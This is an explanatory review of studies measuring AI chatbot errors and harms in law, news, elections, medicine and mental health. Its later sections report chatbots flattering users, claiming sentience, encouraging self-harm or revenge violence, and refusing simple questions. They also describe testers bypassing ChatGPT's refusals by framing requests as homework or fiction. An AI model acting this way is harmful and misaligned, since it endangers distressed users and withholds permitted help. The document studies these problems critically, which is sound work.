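An error rate depends on which questions the researchers ask, where they get the right answers, who grades the replies and what the graders count as an error. Few researchers have a random sample of real users' questions, so most write their own or generate them from a database. Official records can supply the right answer, called the reference answer, to a question such as which judge wrote a decision. Experts have to supply it for harder questions, such as whether a patient needs an ambulance.

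Graders can disagree, so careful teams have some replies graded twice. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI tools for legal research. A second grader, who had not seen the original marks, agreed with them on 41 of 48 replies, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

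Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The team reported a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 37% of the replies.

The rule for counting errors can matter even more. In 2025 journalists graded more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. They found some kind of problem in 81% of the answers, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals; at least one significant problem in 45%, according to the EBU and BBC; and a major problem with accuracy in 20%, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. All three figures describe the same answers, so a rate of 20% in one study and 45% in another may reflect only different rules for counting errors.

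### Asking models about court decisions

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about American case law. They sampled 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of the federal courts and sent more than 800,000 queries across 14 tasks. The easiest tasks included naming the court that had decided a case. One of the hardest was stating the case's central holding, the legal principle it stands for. On the tasks with a recorded answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

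For five of the harder tasks, the team had no reference answers. It asked each question twice, on a setting that lets replies vary, and used GPT-4 to check whether the two replies contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. This method gives only a minimum error rate, because it misses mistakes that a model repeats. It found false statements of the central holding in at least 63% of queries. When the team asked whether one decision agreed with another, a task for which it had reference answers, the models did about as well as random guessing.

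The team also asked questions with a false premise, such as what a judge had written in a dissent when that judge had not dissented. The models often answered as if the dissent existed. Llama 2 seldom did, but it was hardly more reliable because it often denied that the case or the judge existed.

Error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court, especially for its most prominent cases, and highest for the district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin. Dahl and colleagues concluded that the risks are greatest for people who can't afford a lawyer, because their cases are usually in lower courts and they are more likely to start from a mistaken idea of the law.

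The models had to answer without searching, and the random sample included many decisions that few people would ever ask about. The 58% therefore does not measure how often GPT-4 was giving lawyers false answers.

### Tools sold to lawyers

Companies that sell legal research tools try to prevent such errors with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to an LLM, which writes an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested this claim and similar ones with 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they could not pick questions that made the tools look bad. They counted a reply as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and answers without sources as incomplete.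 The last column of the table is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete replies.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI until one allows for how seldom it gave a complete answer.

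LexisNexis's promise could be true in a narrow sense even when an answer is wrong, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer. In an example outside the main test, someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it cited a real decision by a different judge. An answer from Westlaw's tool described the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. A lawyer can check in seconds whether a case exists, but has to read it to learn that its holding contradicts the tool's answer.

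The study caused a dispute over which products the team had tested. Its first version, in May 2024, covered only one tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. That tool, Ask Practical Law AI, searches guidance written by the company's lawyers, not court decisions. Thomson Reuters objected that lawyers would use a different product, AI-Assisted Research, for most of the questions, and said its internal tests had found that product about 90% accurate. Magesh and colleagues had already asked for access to AI-Assisted Research three times, and the company had refused each time. It granted access after the first results came out, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

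The company's objection to the first version was fair, though it had caused the problem itself. The company's figure of 90% is harder to assess because it didn't publish the questions. Customers may well ask easier questions than the researchers did. Part of Westlaw's poor result may also come from the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If every statement has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten statements has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has a 33% chance.

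The two studies used different questions and definitions, so they don't show that retrieval cut the error rate from 58% to 17%. Magesh and colleagues made a valid comparison by putting their own questions to GPT-4 without retrieval, and it hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools. However, they had told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have added to its errors.

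LexisNexis released a second version of its tool in April 2024, just as the team finished testing the first. The article appeared in a journal in 2025, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives the article's range of 17% to 33% as the rate for such tools.

### From the tool to the courtroom

Neither study shows what happened to a client. The best source for that is Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives its size as 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, up from the 206 that NPR (2025) reported in July 2025.

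Public court records can show every step from a false output to its consequences. Filings are usually public, anyone can check whether a cited case exists, and opposing lawyers are paid to look. If they find a fake case, the judge can order the person who filed it to explain how it got there, and must then decide in writing what to do about it. There is no similar process when a chatbot gives someone bad advice about a tax return or a rash.

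The records support part of what Dahl and colleagues predicted. By Vaquill AI's count, 885 of the 1,492 American cases in the database in October 2026 involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by cheap AI tools. But these are counts, not rates, so they don't show that people without lawyers are more likely to file a fake citation.

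Specialist legal tools appear in the records too. Most entries about American lawyers don't identify the tool, but Vaquill AI found 30 to 40 that name a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The appeals court warned in April 2026 that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

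The consequences vary widely. Among the entries about American lawyers that give a dollar figure, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, though these sums mix fines with the other side's legal fees. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. In New York, a federal judge ended a case as a sanction for an attorney's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge's order links the false citations to the end of the case, a link nobody could establish in Roberto Mata's suit against Avianca.

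Many clients seem to lose little when their lawyers cite fake cases. Charlotin said in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some of these lawyers still win "because they were right on the merits". But the other side and the court lose time, as they did in Mata's case.

The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by November 23. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The fourth quarter was a little more than half over, and at the same pace would end with about 200 cases, which is still a steep fall. But recent figures tend to rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, so at least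 33 of those must belong to earlier quarters. Lawyers may also have become more careful, and judges may have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them.

A drop in invented cases doesn't mean that other errors have become rarer. Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations are the most common error in the database, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations are also frequent. A tool that looks up cases before it answers should invent fewer of them, but it can still misstate a real case, and fewer judges will notice that error.

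Scientific papers are another public record that anyone can check for invented citations. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were hallucinated in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career researchers. The fake references gave extra credit to scholars who were already prominent, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. This audit comes closer than the court database to measuring frequency, because it covers papers that nobody had complained about. It reveals less about injury, because nobody rules on what a reader lost by trusting a fake reference, as a judge can in a court case.

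### News

The EBU and the BBC tested the answers ordinary people get to questions about current affairs. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and graded the replies in June and July 2025. In one reply, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died.

Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. Sourcing problems included missing sources and claims wrongly attributed to a broadcaster. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had one in less than 25%. Across all four assistants, 45% of answers had a significant problem of some kind, but this average doesn't represent any one assistant well because Gemini's rate was 76%, more than double that of any other.

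Broadcasters are independent of the AI companies, but they have a stake in the results because chatbots compete with them for readers. EBU (2025) also announced that its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. The graders knew they were judging how well a competitor had used their own employers' work. This is a reason to give more weight to errors that anyone can check, such as naming the wrong pope, than to judgements about whether an answer gave enough context.

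The study includes some evidence of progress. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in the new one. Comparing the 51% with the 45% for all the broadcasters would understate the improvement. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, which would show whether the models of late 2026 do better on similar questions.

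All of these figures describe what the models output. Surveys add a little about how many people use AI for news and how many trust it. The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that 7% of people who get news online, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants for it. In BBC research from the same year, just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Neither survey measured how many people believed a particular false answer, or what they did because of it.

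### Elections

A false answer about an election can do damage that is hard to reverse, because a voter who goes to the wrong place or misses a deadline can't try again. AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, two European research groups, tested Microsoft's Bing Chat before the October 2023 elections for the Swiss parliament and the state parliaments of Bavaria and Hesse. They found factual errors in about a third of its answers, including wrong dates, outdated lists of candidates and invented scandals. Some of the wrong answers cited sources that had the facts right. Bing Chat also evaded about 40% of the questions, even simple ones. The groups told Microsoft about the errors, but found little improvement when they tested again a month later.

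The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, ran a similar test in the United States in January 2024. More than 40 people, including state and local election officials, rated five models' answers to 26 questions that voters might ask. They judged about half of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. For example, Llama 2 produced the false answer that Californians could vote by text message. Election officials are about as good a source of reference answers as one could find. But with only 26 answers per model, the margin of error for each model's results is up to 19 percentage points either way.

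The companies mainly objected that the testers had used APIs. Meta pointed out that the public doesn't use Llama 2 through an API, and some consumer apps had safeguards that directed questions about voting to official sites. The objection is sound, so the results do not estimate what users of the apps saw.

The most direct evidence on whether chatbots mislead voters comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it is mostly reassuring. In a survey after the British general election of July 2024, about 13% of eligible voters said they had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. The institute then ran randomized experiments with 2,858 people, who researched political issues either with a chatbot or by searching the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount.

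This result is compatible with the audits. People can learn more truths than falsehoods from a source that makes many mistakes, and an average can hide a few people who were badly misled. The experiments also dealt with political issues, whereas the most damaging errors in the audits concerned how, when and where to vote. To find out whether such errors stopped anyone from voting, researchers could ask people who were turned away from polling stations what sources they had used for voting information. They would also have to separate these errors from deliberate propaganda, which people can produce with the same models.

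### Medicine

Doctors may see an injury without seeing the AI answer that led to it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in a medical journal, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily.

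A man who had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

The injury is beyond doubt, and the blood test identifies the chemical that caused it. It is less certain what ChatGPT told the man, because the doctors never saw the conversation. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes his account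 plausible but doesn't prove it. The plan to give up chloride was also his own, and he might have found bromide through an ordinary search. Asked about the case, OpenAI referred to its terms of service, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. The terms say that its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness.

One case can't show whether people in general make better or worse decisions with a chatbot. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this in a randomized trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden, terrible headache, and asked what the cause might be and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would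 normally use, often a search engine. Panels of doctors had agreed on the right answers.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

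The transcripts suggest that users often left out important symptoms and that, when a model did mention the right condition, many failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The team also tried replacing the human participants with simulated users, but their results didn't predict how real people would do, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on simulated patients.

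The trial recorded what people decided after reading the chatbot's replies, so it is better evidence than any audit of how people respond to them. But it doesn't show that anyone was injured. The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or call a doctor whatever the chatbot advised. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. However, the trial's models could already name the condition, so more knowledge alone would not close the gap. A model might close it by prompting users for details they left out, such as a symptom or a man's reason for wanting to replace the chloride in his diet.

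Doctors don't automatically benefit from using a capable model. In an American trial published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored much higher than either group.

The clearest benefit comes from a tool that clinicians did not have to prompt. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI tested a tool that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and alerts them to possible mistakes. They compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in total, at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. The evidence is not independent, because OpenAI helped run the study and supplied the model, but it is stronger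 than a test on invented cases because the patients were real.

Fewer errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool reported that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake. A trial would need follow-up reports from about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point.

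## Delusions, self-harm and dependence

A blood test showed that bromide had poisoned the man who used it in place of salt, but doctors have no such test for what made someone delusional or suicidal. They also rarely see the person's earlier conversations with a chatbot. Researchers have therefore posed as users in distress, read the chat logs of people who came to harm, searched psychiatric records and run trials.

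Many people confide in chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 24% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for mental health and 16% for companionship. In a 2025 survey by Ryan McBain and colleagues, about 13% of young Americans said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than 90% of those said the advice was helpful.

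### Posing as a user in distress

A tester who pretends to be suicidal can ask a chatbot dangerous questions without endangering a patient, count every reply and repeat the questions after the model is updated. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues sent chatbots messages that a therapist would recognise as symptoms, such as one from a user who said he knew he was dead. Chatbots sometimes replied with sympathy but didn't tell him he was alive. The models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists.

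McBain's team had 13 clinicians rate 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions and never answered the most dangerous. In the second most dangerous group, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini was more cautious, but it also declined to answer requests for basic statistics. Repeating each question makes these rates precise, but the team asked each one on its own, without the conversation in which a real person would ask it.

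Later tests used complete fictional characters. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute published *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment of the settings and safeguards that OpenAI had introduced under that name on August 18. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

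| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is correct, but ChatGPT had missed almost as many before the launch. The share it made fell from 77% to 74%, which chance could easily explain with 201 prompts in each round. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in hotline referrals, which was more than two standard errors. That drop was steepest for depression, where the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. The share fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.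 The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between rounds, so the new settings are not the only possible cause.

The clinicians who reviewed the replies thought much of the advice was sound. ChatGPT refused to tell a 13-year-old with an eating disorder how little she could eat, and it repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. But while nearly every reply to a crisis prompt before the launch contained at least one question, such as whether the teenager felt faint, only 13% did afterwards. An hour into one conversation about disordered eating, the app asked the user to rate it on the App Store.

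### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI promises to notify a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if it detects signs of serious danger. To find out what triggers an alert, the institute's testers created more than a dozen new accounts and played four characters on them, for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. One character, a 13-year-old named Priya, asked how to injure herself. When ChatGPT refused, she presented the request as a school project and then as a question about cooking. All the characters disclosed their problems explicitly, but no parent received an alert.

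The longer round of testing produced four alerts, two before the launch and two after it. They went to parents linked to accounts on which testers had raised such subjects for weeks. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. That is a reasonable guess, but the older accounts were also paid, while the new ones were free. OpenAI also told the institute that alerts work only after two accounts have been linked for about three hours, and some of the new accounts had not been linked that long.

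The institute stood by its interpretation because other accounts had been linked for longer, but it didn't publish how many. If ten accounts had been linked long enough to produce an alert and none did, the system would almost certainly be missing explicit disclosures. The test would be much less informative with only two such accounts.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to other findings too. The company said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. Both sides could be right, because the number of hotlines displayed would rise if more teenagers brought up suicide, even if ChatGPT gave a hotline in a smaller share of its replies. The share of crisis conversations in which OpenAI displayed a hotline would be better evidence. OpenAI also said that its software can take two weeks to identify a user as a minor.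 The institute had tested this for only seven days, on accounts that gave the user's age as 19 at registration but whose supposed owners said in conversation that they were 13.

The two organisations also disagree about what alerts are for. OpenAI (2025) described them as a measure for rare cases that its systems and trained reviewers identify, and it protects the teenager's privacy by limiting what it tells parents. A low threshold for alerts would send many parents false alarms and could put some teenagers in danger. One of the institute's own characters, a 14-year-old called Amara, has an abusive father and writes that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Even so, the institute found that with some mental health apps made for teenagers, a parent received a phone call within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

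Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control. It let OpenAI check a draft for errors. It didn't measure how often its scorers agreed with one another.

### Two tests of the same chatbot

The institute had found that ChatGPT generally didn't give teenagers instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. *Safety Not Found*, a report published in November 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Harm (known in 2025 as the Center for Countering Digital Hate), seems to contradict this. The center judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children harmful, and 82% after simple workarounds, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

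According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), the researchers used four accounts registered to 13-year-olds in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. They sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and about 49 of the replies were harmful. They then disguised the other 71 or so requests, for example as homework or fiction, and about 49 of those also got harmful replies. They didn't retry prompts that had already produced a harmful reply, so the total could only rise. The 82% is therefore the share of requests that a persistent user could get answered, not the share of ChatGPT's replies that were harmful.

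The center and the institute disagree partly because of how the center defined harm. It counted a reply as harmful if it contained information that could enable dangerous behaviour, even if ChatGPT had added a warning and a crisis number. The institute would have counted the same reply as a referral because it included the crisis number. The two groups also used different prompts. Their findings on alerts roughly agree. The center's four parent accounts received three alerts in total, all about suicide or self-harm, and the American and Canadian accounts received none.

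In *Fake Friend*, the center's 2025 test, 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) were harmful, Education Week (2025) reported. OpenAI answered that it was still working on ChatGPT's behaviour, according to PBS. The fall from 53% to 41% is not good evidence of improvement, because the prompts changed and a sample of 120 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The center is independent of OpenAI but not neutral, since it campaigns for stronger rules and says its 2025 research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against the company.

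Adults wrote all of these prompts. Some real teenagers would give up after one refusal, and others would spend months using a chatbot that kept details from their earlier conversations. Simulated patients poorly predicted how real people behaved in the Oxford trial of medical advice, and there is no particular reason to expect simulated teenagers to be better. No child read any of the replies, so these tests show only what ChatGPT can send to a child.

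### Nineteen people who came to harm

Chat logs from people who were harmed contain information that scripted tests lack, such as how a real person reacted over weeks or months. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues collected such logs through a survey advertised to people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit that supports such people. They excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions. The remaining logs came from 19 people and contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

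There were too many messages for the researchers to read closely, so they wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do, and had a version of Google's Gemini 3 apply them. One code covers users who express a delusion, and another covers chatbots that claim to be conscious. The model scored how well each code fitted each message from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. Most codes counted as present at a score of seven or more, but the codes for self-harm and violence required at least nine.

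To check these labels, people on the team judged 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. For each code, they took ten messages that the model had marked as matching and ten at random. The model's labels matched the majority of the human raters 77.9% of the time. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.566, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.613 on a version of the statistic for several raters. Agreement was much lower on some codes. The model's kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance, for whether a chatbot had exaggerated its own abilities.

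Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones. They did not read the hundreds of thousands of unflagged messages, and people often use euphemisms for suicide, so the true numbers may be higher. The study's best-known percentages were not checked this completely.

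The model classified 15.5% of users' messages as expressing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbots' messages as claiming or implying that the chatbot was sentient. One chatbot wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.

Moore and colleagues also classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. That figure includes messages that restated what the user had said to show understanding, which is much less clearly sycophantic than telling a user that an idea is worth billions. Good therapists also restate what people say, as do chatbots in ordinary conversations, which makes the figure less alarming. Without logs from people who came to no harm, nobody can tell how unusual it is.

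After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One passage of the preprint gives 17% for encouragement, but the published summary uses the higher figure. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

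In these conversations, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suspect that such replies keep people talking, but someone who is already infatuated is likely both to write romantic messages and to stay longer. A developer could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly assigning some users a version that declines romance.

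None of these percentages measures how common the problem is. The 15.5% is a share of messages, not people, and everyone in the sample had shown signs of delusion because the researchers removed those who hadn't. The 19 volunteers could have come from a population with a few dozen such cases or a few hundred thousand.

The logs come closer to establishing injury than any scripted test. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Others lost relationships or damaged their careers, and journalists had independently confirmed some of the events. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had had similar experiences. Many had started by using a chatbot for practical tasks such as work or writing. Some went on to apply for patents or contact strangers about their discoveries. They described lost sleep, lost money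 and strained relationships.

Most of these people survived and now believe that the chatbot misled them. People who still hold the delusion are unlikely to answer an advertisement about harmful chatbots. Moore and colleagues also had no diagnoses or medical histories, and many logs didn't include everything a person had typed. OpenAI supported the research with a gift and API credits, though the results are unfavorable to the company.

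### What psychiatrists wrote down

Medical records include diagnoses, which the chat logs lack. A team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots. Chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The most common were worse delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The study, by Olsen and colleagues, appeared in 2026 and had no outside funding.

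The search also found patients who may have benefited from using chatbots, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Clinicians probably record such uses less often than harmful ones, because they have no reason to change the treatment of a patient who feels less lonely.

Thirty-eight out of 54,000 patients is about 0.07%. This happens to match OpenAI's estimate of the share of its weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures measure different things. The count of 38 is also a poor estimate of how many patients a chatbot harmed. It includes a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot, the clinician recorded it, and the note contained one of the search terms. If clinicians recorded one case in twenty, the true number would be 760, or 1.4% of patients. Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". But clinicians may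 also wrongly attribute harm to a chatbot, which would make the count too high.

The number of notes describing possible harm rose over time. Østergaard thinks part of the increase comes from greater awareness among staff. A doctor who has read about "AI psychosis" is more likely to ask about chatbots, so recorded cases could double in a year even if no more patients were harmed. Chatbot use was also growing, so the trend can't show whether the increase came from more dangerous chatbots, more users or more attentive doctors. Hospitals could largely solve this problem by asking every new patient the same few questions about chatbots, including whether chatbots help them.

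A clinician may also note that a patient's paranoia grew worse while he was using ChatGPT, without knowing whether its replies affirmed his belief that his neighbours were spying on him or advised him to call his doctor. Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions, so his team was looking for a link it expected to find. The team states that the study doesn't prove causation.

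### What trials have found

The MIT Media Lab worked with OpenAI on the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

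An early version of the paper reported some benefits from the voices, at least for people who used them moderately. The revised version found no significant effect of the randomly assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four. News reports concentrated on this link with heavier use, which was not randomly assigned.

The trial could not show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than having no chatbot, because every participant had one. Its null result is reassuring in that it suggests typing or talking to the chatbot makes little difference for ordinary users. But participants used it for only about five minutes a day on average, far less than people who sent 20,000 messages, so the result has little bearing on the people in Moore and colleagues' study.

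In a companion study, Jason Phang and colleagues (2025), mostly at OpenAI, ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Signs of emotional engagement were rare in most people's conversations and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. If harm is concentrated in the same way, it will barely show up in an average over all users. The study depended on OpenAI's private data, so outsiders can't repeat it.

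Some trials have found benefits. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the rest were on a waiting list. Among those with depression, users' symptoms fell by about half on average, significantly more than in the waiting group. This is good evidence that such a chatbot can help people more than being on a waiting list, but it doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist or that ChatGPT would work as well. The researchers had trained Therabot on conversations modelled on therapy, staff monitored the messages for emergencies, and the trial excluded people with active psychosis. Østergaard says he is "not impressed" by the trials of chatbot therapy so far.

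Companion chatbots can also make people feel better for a while. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching online videos. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and about 3% volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These 30 cases are self-reported, like the 19 in the study of chat logs, and deserve the same weight as evidence. They show that a benefit is possible, but not how often it occurs.

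Population surveys mostly find that people who use chatbots heavily are in worse health, but they don't show why. Roy Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 21,000 American adults and found that those who used generative AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than the rest. The survey measured use and mood at the same time. Following the same people for a few years would show whether daily use or depression tended to come first.

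### How agreement could do damage

Sycophancy is the most likely way for a chatbot to strengthen a false belief, and researchers can study it safely with milder beliefs. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment shows how people respond to sycophancy, which no scripted test can do, but it does not show that sycophancy can make them ill.

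The problem may be worse for people in distress. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained five models to sound warmer and found that the warmer models made more factual errors and more often endorsed users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. The tests measured only the models' replies. If the result holds for commercial chatbots, they are less likely to correct the people who most need it.

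Repeated praise from a chatbot can mislead even a careful person. Suppose a man thinks his new theory of physics has a 10% chance of being right. He believes that the chatbot is twice as likely to praise a good theory as a bad one, and that each reply is a fresh judgement. Each round of praise should then double his odds, taking them from 1 to 9 to 32 to 9 after five rounds, or a 78% chance. But if the chatbot praises nearly everything, its replies contain no information and he should have stayed at 10%. A friend would have objected or lost interest long before the fifth round. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) explores this idea in simulations where even a perfectly rational user can become confident of something false. The simulations show that the mechanism could work, but they are not evidence that it has made anyone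 ill.

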